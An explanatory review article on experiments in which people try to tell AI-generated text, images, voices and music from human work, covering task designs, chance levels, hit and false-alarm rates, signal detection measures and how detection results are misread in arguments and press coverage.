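# What Follows When People Cannot Tell AI-Generated Work from Human Work

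## Detection studies and the conclusions drawn from them

A detection study is an experiment in which people judge whether a human or an AI made a work. The work can be a text, a picture, a voice, a song or a computer program, and its provenance is who or what made it. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a review of papers from 2025 and 2026, Ramos (2026) counted at least 16 detection studies published in the first three months of 2026. Many detection studies report that people do about as well as they would by guessing. Readers, and quite often the researchers themselves, then conclude that the AI's work is as good as a person's, that the AI understands, that it is dangerous, or that it is safe to use.

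### Noll's Mondrian experiment

The design is much older than today's AI systems. In *Human or Machine*, A. Michael Noll (1966), an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, showed 100 people a computer-drawn picture and a Piet Mondrian painting side by side and asked which the computer had drawn. The painting, "Composition With Lines" (1917), has short black vertical and horizontal bars scattered inside a cropped circle. Noll wrote a program for an IBM 7094 that placed similar bars at random inside a circle, made each one vertical or horizontal with equal probability, chose its length and width at random from fixed ranges, and shortened the bars near the top, as Mondrian had. Noll then adjusted the program by trial and error until the result looked reasonably like the painting. Such a program, built from rules and random numbers, would not be called AI today.

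Noll photocopied the photographs of the two pictures because they differed in quality, which would have given the answer away. Each participant received the pair labelled A and B, with the labels swapped for some. In one questionnaire, Noll explained that a computer had drawn one of the pictures and asked which. In another, he asked which picture the person preferred. Half of the participants answered the preference question first. Of the 100 participants, 98 worked at Bell Labs.

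Only 28% correctly identified the computer's picture, and 59% preferred it to the Mondrian. The 59% is weak evidence of a preference, because a fair coin gives 59 or more heads in 100 tosses about 4% of the time, which passes the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test. The 28% is far below what guessing would produce. Among the 69 people in technical jobs, 35% were right, against 13% of the other 31. The paper reports a chi-square statistic of 149.8 for that gap, which is impossible with 100 people. Recomputed from the percentages, it is about 4, which is still just significant. The written reasons suggest that the non-technical staff expected a computer to produce something orderly and associated randomness with human creativity, so they picked the Mondrian as the computer's work.

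The experiment seems to support very few conclusions about the computer, and Noll said much the same. The machine carried out instructions that a person had written and adjusted to make its picture more like the painting. The experiment used one Mondrian and one random pattern, shown as photocopies that did not preserve the painting's size or paint. The clearest finding is that the participants held a mistaken belief about what computer pictures look like. On the preference result, Noll noted that people do not generally accept a jury's vote as settling artistic merit, and described the study as a comparison of two patterns that differed in order and randomness. Noll also expected that more programming would eventually produce a pair that nobody could tell apart, and thought that repeating the experiment with such a pair would not reveal much.

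Later accounts of the experiment did not always keep to those limits. The art magazine Studio International (1967) soon reported the 59% figure as the result of a "fascinating experiment". In a later interview, *On computer art*, Noll said the aim was to find out whether people would like a computer-generated image as much as a painting by Mondrian, which is a broader question than the one about order and randomness.

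### Four ways to set the task

Accuracy is the share of judgements that are correct. Interpreting it requires knowing the chance level, which is the score expected from guessing and depends on how the researchers designed the task.

In the simplest task, participants judge one work at a time. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which listeners heard a single clip of English speech, could replay it as often as they liked, and answered "real" or "fake". The software chose a genuine recording half the time, so a listener who guessed at random or always gave the same answer would score about 50%. If 80% of the clips were fake, random guessing would still score about 50%, but always answering "fake" would score 80%.

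In a pair task, the judge sees or hears two works and says which one an AI made. Noll's experiment had this form. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) reports another, in which listeners heard one song by an independent artist and one generated by AI. Guessing again scores 50%, or 33% if there are three works and only one is by an AI. A judge who suspects every work gains no advantage, because they still have to pick one. The choice of pairs affects the result, though. In the song study, listeners did no better than guessing when the researchers paired songs at random, but could tell which was which when the two songs closely resembled each other.

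A live conversation lets the judge ask questions. This format descends from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators exchange text messages with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the human. When the AI was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators chose it as the human 73% of the time. They were therefore right in 27% of those games, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

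Other researchers use a two-party version, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. Jones and Bergen argue that the two designs support different inferences. Doing well in the two-party version shows that a system is easy to mistake for a person, while reaching 50% in the three-party version shows that it is indistinguishable from one, at least to those interrogators in that time. The inferences differ because interrogators in the two-party version can call everybody human. In an earlier two-party study, interrogators judged GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time, but that figure means little without the rate at which the same interrogators judged real people to be human.

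Some studies allow a judge to decline to answer, which changes the chance level again. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finnish where judges could say "undecided". In 36 games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The study's score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total, which gives 0.03, where guessing scores 0. The raw accuracy was 47%, but it should not be compared with 50%, because judges could decline to answer.

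In all of these tasks the judges know that an AI may be involved. Researchers can also slip AI works into ordinary use without telling anyone. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this kind at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. The researchers created student accounts and used them to submit 63 scripts by GPT-4 to five take-home psychology exams, for which real students submitted 1,134 scripts. The markers flagged 4 of the 63 for some form of misconduct or poor practice, and mentioned AI in 2 of those cases.

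It is hard to say how well guessing would do here, because the markers were not asked whether each script was AI-written. A marker who suspected nothing would catch none of the AI scripts but would still judge 95% of all the scripts correctly, provided the students wrote their own. To interpret the detection rate, readers would need to know how often the same markers flagged real students' scripts, which the paper does not report.

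People can be much better at detecting AI when they have been warned about it. Ramos cites a small study by Kober and colleagues in which participants who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not been warned.

### Hits, false alarms and what accuracy leaves out

In a hypothetical test, one person judges 100 works one at a time, 50 made by an AI and 50 made by people.

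| | Judge answers "AI" | Judge answers "human" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI works | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Human works | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The judge is right 35 + 30 = 65 times out of 100, an accuracy of 65%. The hit rate is the share of AI works that the judge calls AI, which is 35 out of 50, or 70%. The false alarm rate is the share of human works that the judge calls AI, which is 20 out of 50, or 40%.

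Discrimination means responding differently to AI works and human works, whether or not the labels are right. The judge in the table discriminates, because they answer "AI" for 70% of the AI works and 40% of the human works. Attribution means giving a work the right label, and it usually but not always accompanies discrimination. If every answer in the table were reversed, the hit rate would be 30%, the false alarm rate 60% and the accuracy 35%. The judge would still separate the two groups as well as before, but with the labels swapped. A score well below chance is therefore evidence of discrimination. Something like this reversal happened at Bell Labs, where 72 of 100 people took the Mondrian for the computer's picture.

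A judge who answers "AI" to 40 of the 50 works in each group has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 80%. The judge's accuracy is 50%, and the judge has not distinguished the two groups. A hit rate alone therefore cannot show that anyone can tell AI works from human ones.

Comparing both rates over time can also show a change that would be unclear from either one alone. Müller and Choong compared their 2026 results with those of a 2021 study that used the same game. The hit rate barely moved, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but the false alarm rate rose from 27.3% to 35.9%. They read this as growing distrust of real recordings, with little change in people's ability to catch fake ones.

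In the Reading exams the hit rate was about 6%, but without the false alarm rate it is unclear whether the markers were distinguishing AI scripts from student scripts. If they also flagged around 72 of the 1,134 student scripts, or about 6%, they were not. If they flagged two or three, they were, although they still missed nearly all of the AI scripts.

### The arguments built on these results

A detection result describes how certain judges performed on a certain task with certain works. Drawing a conclusion about the AI from it requires at least one more premise, which often goes unstated.

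One conclusion drawn from detection studies is that the AI work is as good as a person's. For example, Wachholz and colleagues, whose study appears in Ramos's table, asked six coaches and recreational athletes about training plans for a half-marathon. They concluded that the quality of AI output has reached a level where even professional coaches often cannot tell who wrote a plan. This inference assumes that any difference in quality worth caring about would have led these judges to label the plans correctly. It also assumes that the human plans were good, since matching a bad plan proves little. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) lists Turing-type listening tests among the most common ways to evaluate AI music, but warns that they conflate indistinguishability with aesthetic or creative success. Noll had asked about identification and preference separately,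 and found no association between the answers.

The usual argument for understanding is that people cannot tell the system from a person in conversation, so it must understand what it is talking about or have human-like intelligence. This assumes that nothing without understanding could converse well enough to pass with such judges. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature*, answers yes and cites the 73% result for GPT-4.5, but does not rely on it alone. The passage, which the website Briefly reproduces, also cites olympiad mathematics and scientific hypotheses that held up in experiments. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, the comment treats the Turing test as the first tier in a series of more demanding evidence. Jones and Bergen, who ran the GPT-4.5 experiment, are more cautious about what it measures. One interpretation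 they offer is that it tests humanlikeness and bears only indirectly on intelligence.

Detection researchers more readily draw conclusions about danger. Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of "substitutability", meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing, and they connect that to social engineering and misinformation. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) similarly connects its results to fraudulent phone calls. Its participants took a cloned voice to belong to the real speaker about 80% of the time, and recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. "People cannot tell, so it is dangerous" needs more additional premises than the other arguments do. The inability to tell is dangerous only if someone uses the system to deceive, the people targeted rely on their own ears or eyes, the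 mistake harms them, and being able to tell would have protected them. Scarfe and colleagues provide evidence for some of these premises in the case of exams. They call AI a serious threat to academic integrity, and report both that AI scripts were missed and that the AI's grades were on average about half a grade boundary above the students'. The grades matter because students would have little reason to cheat with AI if the scripts went undetected but failed.

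The same kind of finding can also be used to argue for the opposite conclusion. Ramos lists a study by Franke and colleagues in which 45 licensed mental health clinicians could not tell AI-written advice from expert advice. Ramos also lists one by Zanardo and colleagues in which readers, particularly non-specialists, could not tell some AI-generated reports on spinal scans from human ones. A hospital or software company might reason that if clinicians cannot tell the difference, the system can safely replace the expert. That follows only if errors that could hurt a patient are visible to someone reading the advice or report, and common enough to appear in the sample the judges saw.

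## What people scored on text, images, voices and music

Across many detection studies, people correctly label 50% to 60% of works on average, while guessing would usually score 50%. Results in individual studies have ranged from 28% to 100%.

The largest pooled estimate, covering research up to 2024, comes from *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), which combined 56 papers with a total of 86,155 participants. It uses "deepfake" for any AI-generated content made to pass as real, including text. The abstract of an earlier version, titled *As good as chance*, reports overall accuracy of 55.5%, with an interval from 48.9% to 62.1%.

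"Chance" here means only that the interval includes 50%. The interval for text runs from 37% to 66%, so people's average accuracy might be well below 50% or well above it. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still images of faces with 13,197 participants. They found almost the same average accuracy, 56.1%, but concluded that people do better than chance.

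*As good as chance* also reports in its abstract that people have a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake, and describes this as worse than chance. The 39% appears to be a hit rate (the share of fakes people identified). If so, it can't show that people did worse than chance without a false alarm rate (the share of real works they called fake). A hit rate of 39% and a false alarm rate of 28% would match the overall accuracy of 55.5% if there were equal numbers of real and fake works.

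| Medium | Pooled accuracy up to 2024, from Diel and colleagues | Results pooled | Accuracy in single studies, 2024–2026 | Participants in most of these studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 52% (37–66%) | 15 | mostly 50–66%, extremes 28% and 100% | 2 to 600 |
| Images | 53% (42–65%) | 18 | mostly 54–76%, extremes 47% and 85% | 34 to 12,500 |
| Voices | 62% (38–83%) | 8 | 52–75% | 36 to 300 |
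| Video | 57% (48–67%) | 26 | – | – |
| Music | – | – | about 50% on random pairs, higher on similar songs | – |

### Ramos's review of 30 recent studies

For the April 2026 review, Ramos searched one database, Scopus, screened the first 1,200 of 22,541 records in order of relevance, and kept 30 studies. Seventeen, with 2,285 participants in total, cast doubt on whether people do better than chance, and Ramos gives their accuracies as 28% to 67%. Six, with 916 participants, concluded that people can tell AI-generated work from human work, with accuracies from 61% to 100%. The other seven drew no clear conclusion and reported accuracies from 54% to 78%, so all three groups overlap between 61% and 67%.

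The lowest and highest scores are unusual cases. The 28% is the chance that a language instructor recognised a machine translation, so it appears to be a hit rate rather than an accuracy. The 100% comes from two expert poets who both picked out the AI's poem. Ramos counts the study by Kober and colleagues among the 17 doubtful studies, but the range for those 17 leaves out the 85% scored by participants who had been warned about chatbots.

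Ramos considered the studies too different to pool, but drew a 95% confidence interval around each accuracy. Most of the papers reported only the total share of correct answers, so Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size. A rater who judged 50 works therefore counts the same as a rater who judged one.

This matters a lot for small studies, and ten of the 30 had between 2 and 20 raters. In one, by Goodman and colleagues, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With a sample size of two, even a perfect score has an interval from 34% to 100%, so no result from this study could have counted as above chance. The half-marathon study by Wachholz and colleagues had six raters and 67% accuracy, giving an interval from about 30% to 90%. It is one of the 17 doubtful studies, but it is too small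 to show whether those coaches and athletes could tell the difference.

Of Ramos's 34 accuracy estimates (four studies supplied two each), 8 have intervals entirely above 50% and 1 has an interval entirely below it. The other 25 intervals include 50%, which does not establish that people were guessing. Ramos nevertheless concludes that people in general do not reliably distinguish AI content from human content better than chance.

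Treating every judgement as independent would make the intervals too narrow, because people tend to make the same mistakes about the same works. Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025) estimated the size of this effect in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, one of Ramos's 30 studies. Their 104 participants made 5,200 judgements, but they saw only 50 images, some much harder than others, so the judgements carried about as much information as 197 independent ones. Showing more images would have added more information than recruiting more people.

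Study size also complicates Ramos's suggestion that people detect AI voices more easily than AI text. All three estimates for voices were above chance, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text. The suggestion may be true, but all ten studies with 20 raters or fewer were about text, and their small size made their estimates the least likely to be clearly above 50%.

### Text

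Larger studies of text tend to find that people do somewhat better than chance. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, showed 214 people texts from a set of 500, half of them written by AI, in ten genres. They discarded low-quality responses, and about 59% of the remaining 7,943 judgements were correct. Participants leaned slightly towards answering "human". They did better on structured and factual formats than on more complex genres, and their accuracy varied with which AI had written the text. Practice improved accuracy by only 0.1–0.2%.

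*Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (Chein, Martinez and Barone, 2024) found similar accuracy, 57%, among 187 people who judged texts one at a time. They scored 60% on general-interest topics and 54% on science. The best-performing tenth were right more than 70% of the time, so some people have a real, if limited, ability to tell AI text from human text. Participants also saw pairs of social media comments, one human and one AI, and picked the human comment 78% of the time. The comments were a different kind of text, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from seeing two side by side.

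Szabó and colleagues ran one of the largest text studies in Ramos's review. Their 576 Hungarian readers correctly judged whether a person or an AI had written a short narrative 66% of the time. In a smaller study by Šindlerová and colleagues, 60 trainee teachers scored 49.9% on student essays.

A few text studies report much higher scores. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for the upper limit of human accuracy, and their 19 annotators averaged 87.6% across 16 datasets in nine languages. Ordinary readers score well below that in most studies, but the result shows that these texts contained differences a person could find.

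### Images

The best-known image result comes from Microsoft's online "Real or Not" quiz. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements by 12,500 people who played the quiz in the first week of August 2024. Each player saw 15 images, one at a time, drawn from about 350 real images and 700 AI images. The researchers mixed easy and hard AI images because they wanted a realistic sample of what people come across online.

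Players were right 62% of the time, which Roca and colleagues describe as only slightly better than flipping a coin. About two thirds of the images that players saw were AI-generated, so always answering "AI" would have scored about 68%. Players did learn something from looking, since they called 63% of the AI images AI but only about 40% of the real ones (a figure inferred from the totals). Somebody who answered "AI" equally often without looking would have scored about 52%. Players were most successful with pictures of people and least successful with landscapes. The three images that fooled the most players were all real photographs, and only 12.6% of answers were right for one of them, a picture of US troops in Afghanistan.

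In April 2025, Högemann and colleagues tested 104 German-speaking adults on images without faces. They showed them 25 real photographs of landscapes, buildings and interiors, along with five images from each of five AI generators. Participants classified 63.7% of all the images correctly, recognising about 68% of the AI images and 59% of the real photographs. The abstract gives 63.7% as the score for AI images alone, but the results section shows that it covers both kinds.

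Recognition rates varied widely between image generators. Participants recognised 87% of the images from Kolors as AI-generated, but 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev. They also took 41% of the real photographs for AI, so they judged FLUX.1-dev images to be real more often than they did actual photographs. The FLUX.1-dev figure is based on five images that the researchers selected, and a different five might have given a quite different figure.

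People's scores on portraits have differed widely between studies. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 adults judged real portraits and AI versions of them, made in July 2025 with ChatGPT's image generator and Google's Imagen 3. They averaged 85%, and half scored 90% or more. In a follow-up with nearly the same sample, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties. They suggest that the high scores are partly explained by the narrow, clean task. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people averaged 54% on 120 images chosen to be difficult.

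Other image studies fall across the same range. Guarnera, Zangara and colleagues, in *Human Behavior and Emerging Technologies*, report accuracy of 47% to 55%. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people scored 69% on everyday scenes and 60% on more sensitive ones. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports 76% on AI images and 74% on real photographs, with 50,444 participants according to Högemann and colleagues. Accuracy on individual AI images in that study ranged from 32% to 99%, so it is unclear what a general figure for "AI images" would mean.

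### Voices

People usually do better than chance at telling AI-generated voices from human ones, though good copies of a particular person's voice can bring their accuracy close to chance. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid copied the voices of 220 speakers with software from ElevenLabs. They then asked 300 listeners whether single clips, about five seconds long on average, were real or AI-generated. Listeners were right about 67% of the real clips and 61% of the AI ones, both clearly above chance. They did better when the clips were longer or the speech was unscripted.

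Listeners missed about four clones in ten, so "poorly equipped" is a fair description if the worry is a fraudulent phone call. But the study doesn't show that people were guessing. Ramos counts it among the 17 that cast doubt on whether people can beat chance, even though Ramos's own interval for it lies above 50%.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, compared generic AI voices, which imitate nobody in particular, with clones, which copy a real speaker. Both kinds were also made with ElevenLabs. One group of 50 listeners heard 40 human recordings and 40 generic AI voices. They judged 81% of the human voices and 41% of the AI voices to be human, an accuracy of 70%. A second group of 50 heard the same human recordings mixed with clones. They judged 62% of the human voices and 58% of the clones to be human, a difference that was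 not statistically significant, and their accuracy was 52%.

The human recordings had not changed, but listeners were much less willing to believe they were real when the other voices were clones. In a further experiment, 50 new listeners heard real, cloned and generic voices together. They could still barely tell clones from real speakers, though this time the result was just statistically significant. Any ability to detect these clones was probably very small. Ramos counts this study among the six in which people could tell, which is right only for the generic voices.

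There is little research on voices. Ramos found only three studies. The pooled estimate by Diel and colleagues combines eight results and has an interval from 38% to 83%.

### Music and video

There is even less evidence on music. The four media that Diel and colleagues pooled do not include it, and none of Ramos's 30 studies is about music or computer code. This leaves few results to compare with the song-pair experiment in *Echoes of Humanity*. The streaming service Deezer's widely quoted survey is not directly comparable because it reports a share of people, not a share of correct judgements.

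The 2024 meta-analysis has 26 results for video, more than for any other medium, but they all predate the video generators of 2025 and 2026. The results are also inconsistent. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people did only slightly better than chance on videos of people talking, and a large study in which people spotted fabricated political speeches at least 80% of the time. Politicians' speeches are easier in one respect, because viewers already know how the speaker looks and sounds.

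### Scores as the generators improved

The simplest expectation is that accuracy falls towards 50% as AI improves and then stays there, and early research on text fits this well. For *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues recruited 780 people online and asked each to judge whether five stories, news articles or recipes were written by a human or by AI. People who read texts by OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, were right 57.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for its successor, GPT-3. The largest drop was for stories, from 62% to 48%. People in the GPT-3 groups answered "human" about two thirds of the time, although only half of the texts were written by humans. Short training sessions raised accuracy to at most 55%.

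Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, also found that people could not reliably tell AI-generated self-descriptions from human-written ones in job, dating and home-rental profiles. Accuracy was 50% to 52% across their three main experiments. Paying people for correct answers did not help much (51.6%), and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right (51.2%).

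Despite these low scores, there were detectable differences between the AI and human profiles. Jakesch and colleagues asked other readers whether the profiles were nonsensical or repetitive, without asking who wrote them. A simple rule based on those answers labelled 58.8% of profiles correctly, better than the people who had been trying to spot the AI. Participants in the main experiments noticed some useful signs but also relied on misleading ones. For example, they took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, although the human profiles had more of them. When the researchers selected AI profiles to match what people expected of human writing, participants judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

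People scored 57% in Chein and colleagues' study and 59% in *TURING*, up from about 50% with GPT-3, even though language models have improved enormously since then. This doesn't establish that AI text has become easier to spot, because the texts, participants and tasks also changed. Familiarity may explain part of the increase, since millions of people now read chatbot prose regularly, while most of the participants in 2021 had probably never knowingly seen any.

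Image scores show no steady decline either. *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) reports 61.3%, close to the 62% from Microsoft's quiz in 2024 and the 64% from Högemann and colleagues in 2025, but well below the 85% on portraits made that July. Players of the quiz scored below 50% on one of its hardest categories, faces made by generative adversarial networks, a technique from 2014. They found images from DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion easier. Roca and colleagues suggest that the public has learned to recognise the polished, studio-like look of the popular generators. If so, a generator can become easier to spot as it becomes more capable, unless someone asks it for an image that looks like an amateur snapshot.

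Of these media, voices come closest to showing the expected decline in accuracy. The earlier studies cited by Barrington and colleagues found accuracy of 70% to 80%, but did not use the best commercial software of their day. Newer results are lower, at about 64% for the clones in Barrington and colleagues' own study and 52% for those tested by Lavan and colleagues. The best comparison over time comes from an online game that Müller and Choong ran again in 2026. Its hit and false alarm rates imply that accuracy fell from about 73% to 68%, mostly because listeners judged more of the real recordings to be fake.

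There seems to be no published study yet of how well people detect AI-generated text or images from late 2026. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (November 2026) uses recent texts, but its judges are AI models. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the right AI lab for 971 of 973 texts, so recent AI writing still has recognisable features, whether or not human readers notice them. Lancaster University's *Turing text editions*, a pilot project on short text conversations, examines whether more capable models change people's accuracy. By July 2026, it had completed its conversations between a person and an AI and between two AIs.

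Researchers still cite old scores as if they were current. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (September 2026), a paper on Amazon reviewers who suspect a book was written by AI, states in the present tense that people are poor at telling AI text from human text. Its main evidence is the 50–52% from Jakesch and colleagues and the GPT-3 result from Clark and colleagues, both for models that were at least four years old by then.

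## Check what the score measures

Two judges with the same accuracy can differ a lot in how well they separate AI works from human ones. Suppose each looks at 50 AI works and 50 human works. The suspicious judge labels 45 of the AI works and 30 of the human works "AI". The trusting judge labels 20 of the AI works and 5 of the human works "AI". Both are right 65 times out of 100, as was the judge in the earlier example.

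### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, a standard method in research on perception, splits a judge's performance into two parts. It assumes that every work gives the judge an impression of how AI-like it is, and that the judge answers "AI" whenever the impression passes some threshold. The impressions from AI works and from human works each follow a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations:

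d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A judge who can't separate the two kinds of work has a d′ of 0.

Response bias is a leaning towards one answer whatever the work is. The usual measure is the criterion, c, which locates the judge's threshold:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

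A negative c means a leaning towards "AI", and a positive c means a leaning towards "human".

| Judge | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier example | 70% | 40% | 65% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Suspicious | 90% | 60% | 65% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Trusting | 40% | 10% | 65% | 1.03 | +0.77 |

For the suspicious judge, d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. For the trusting judge, it is −0.25 − (−1.28), which is also 1.03. The two judges are equally sensitive, and more sensitive than the judge in the earlier example. With a neutral threshold, each would be right about 70% of the time.

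Their accuracy would also change with the mix of works, although their sensitivity would not. If 80% of the works were by AI, the suspicious judge would score 80% and the trusting judge 50%. If only 10% were by AI, the suspicious judge would score 45% and the trusting judge 85%.

Kim and colleagues found judges like these among the AI models they tested on portraits. Claude Opus 4.8 labeled 96% of the AI portraits as AI-generated, but also 68% of the real photographs. Llama 4 Maverick labeled only 18% of the AI portraits as AI-generated, and under 2% of the photographs. Their accuracies, 64% and 58%, understate how well they can tell the two apart. Their answers imply d′ values of about 1.3 and 1.1, high enough for either model to be right more than 70% of the time with a neutral threshold.

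In the same study, Claude Fable 5 and people in their twenties were almost equally accurate, at 88.6% and 88.5%, but the model's d′ was 3.41 and the people's about 2.4. The model correctly labelled all 132 AI portraits but mislabelled 23% of the real photographs as AI, while the people had almost no bias toward either answer.

Calculating d′ can change how we interpret a result. In Müller and Choong's voice game, the false alarm rate rose from 27.3% in 2021 to 35.9% in 2026, which they interpret as growing distrust of real recordings. But d′ fell from 1.21 to 0.92, so listeners also became worse at telling real voices from fake ones. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes too. With d′ still at 1.21, a false alarm rate of 35.9% would go with a hit rate of about 80%, but the actual hit rate was 71%.

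Researchers sometimes misjudge what a given d′ means. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 785 people judged online posts, and describes their average d′ of 1.64 as slightly better than random guessing. An unbiased judge with that d′ is right about 79% of the time. The d′ was 0.87 for text-only posts, which corresponds to 67%, and 2.83 for social media posts with text and visuals, which corresponds to 92%. The participants leaned towards answering "human", so their actual accuracy was probably somewhat lower than these percentages.

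Bias also matters in studies of training. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a training session in which analysts saw 50 AI images and only 7 real ones, so they might have just learned to answer "AI" more often. That alone raises accuracy for people who start out too trusting. The trusting judge above would go from 65% to 70% by moving to a neutral threshold, without learning anything about images. The researchers therefore compared d′ and c before and after the training.

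In the formula, z is infinite when a rate is 0% or 100%, so researchers commonly add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of AI works, and do the same for false alarms. Claude Fable 5's 132 out of 132 becomes 132.5 out of 133, which is a small change, but the correction matters a lot in small samples. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) calculated d′ separately for each pair of texts, with four judgements behind each rate. Four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%, so no judge in their study could have a d′ above 2.56. Their values are therefore not directly comparable with those of Kim and colleagues.

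"Not sure" answers cause a different problem. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) let people answer "not sure" when asked whether a teammate was an AI, and did not count those answers as either "AI" or "human" when calculating d′. That is reasonable, but the d′ then reflects only the cases where people chose one or the other, and it could be high even if they rarely did.

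### What guessing would score in the Deezer survey

The most widely quoted result about AI music is not an accuracy score. In October 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 adults in eight countries to listen to three tracks, two made by AI and one by people. Deezer (2025), the streaming service that commissioned the survey, announced that 97% "couldn't tell the difference". Reuters' *Are you listening to bots?* (2025) reported that 97% of listeners "cannot distinguish" AI songs from human ones, and in 2026 BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* still reported that only 3% could.

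*97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, O'Brien's article for The Verge, reports that listeners had to label all three tracks correctly to pass, so someone who got two right counted as unable to tell. A listener who flipped a coin for each track would pass ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5% of the time. One who was right about each track 70% of the time would pass 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of the time. If all 9,000 people had been that good, Deezer could still have announced that 66% couldn't tell the difference.

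A strict pass rule doesn't fully explain the result. Coin-flipping would have produced about 1,125 passes, give or take about 60, but the survey had only about 270. Something must have pushed listeners towards the wrong combinations of answers, though not necessarily something they heard.

| How a listener answers | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- |
| Is right 70% of the time on each track | 34% |
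| Knows that exactly one track is human and picks one at random | 33% |
| Flips a coin for each track | 12.5% |
| Picks at random from "AI", "human" and "don't know" for each track | 3.7% |
| Answers "AI" at random to one track in five | 3.2% |
| Always names exactly one track as AI | 0% |

The answer options therefore matter a lot. O'Brien says listeners were asked which of the tracks, "if any", were completely AI-generated. That wording lets a listener name just one track, and anyone who did so failed automatically. Deezer's release does not list the options, so "don't know" may or may not have been one of them. The Independent described the task as picking out the human-made music, which guessing would get right 33% of the time, but Deezer says listeners had to decide whether the tracks were AI-generated.

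People who heard no difference could have produced a pass rate of 3% if most of them leaned towards "human" or named only one track. So although the rate is below the coin-flipping baseline, it doesn't establish that listeners heard a difference and got the labels backwards.

Using the same three tracks for everyone creates another problem. All three were rock, and the human one was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). If 90% of listeners took that recording for AI, at most 10% could pass, however well they judged the other two. A listener's three answers also affect one another, because someone who has already called two tracks AI may expect the third to be human. Nine thousand people are enough to learn about those three tracks, but their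 answers are very weak evidence about AI music in general.

O'Brien played the same tracks to ten people. One passed, and 43% of the individual labels were right, which is about what guessing would produce in such a small group. Several people said that one AI-generated song was so terrible and so obviously AI that it had to be a trap, so they guessed it was real. They got it wrong even though they had noticed a difference.

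With this pass rate, listeners could have labelled anywhere from 3% to 68% of tracks correctly. The figure is 3% if everyone who failed got all three tracks wrong, and 68% if they all got two right. Deezer's release does not give the share of listeners who called each track AI, three numbers that would be enough to calculate the accuracy.

### Scores below chance

A score reliably below chance shows that a judge can tell AI work from human work, as in the earlier example with reversed answers, but only if favouring one answer doesn't change the score expected from guessing. This holds for pair tasks with randomised order and for single judgements when half the works are by AI. In both, a judge with no information scores 50% on average, whatever their bias, and a judge who reliably scores lower has a negative d′.

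Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, showing it two answers to a question about a short story, one written by a person and one by GPT-4. Its d′ was 0.79 when they asked which answer was the AI's and −1.11 when they asked which was the human's. GPT-4's answers were usually longer than people's, and it tended to pick the longer answer in both versions of the task, so it scored above chance on the first question and below chance on the second. Human judges scored above chance on both.

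By the same reasoning, the interrogators who were right in only 27% of Jones and Bergen's GPT-4.5 games could distinguish the AI from people, at least in the sense that they responded differently to it. Something about its writing seemed more human to them than the real humans' writing did. This kind of mistake is worse than guessing for someone trying not to be fooled, but it is evidence that the AI's output differs from a human's.

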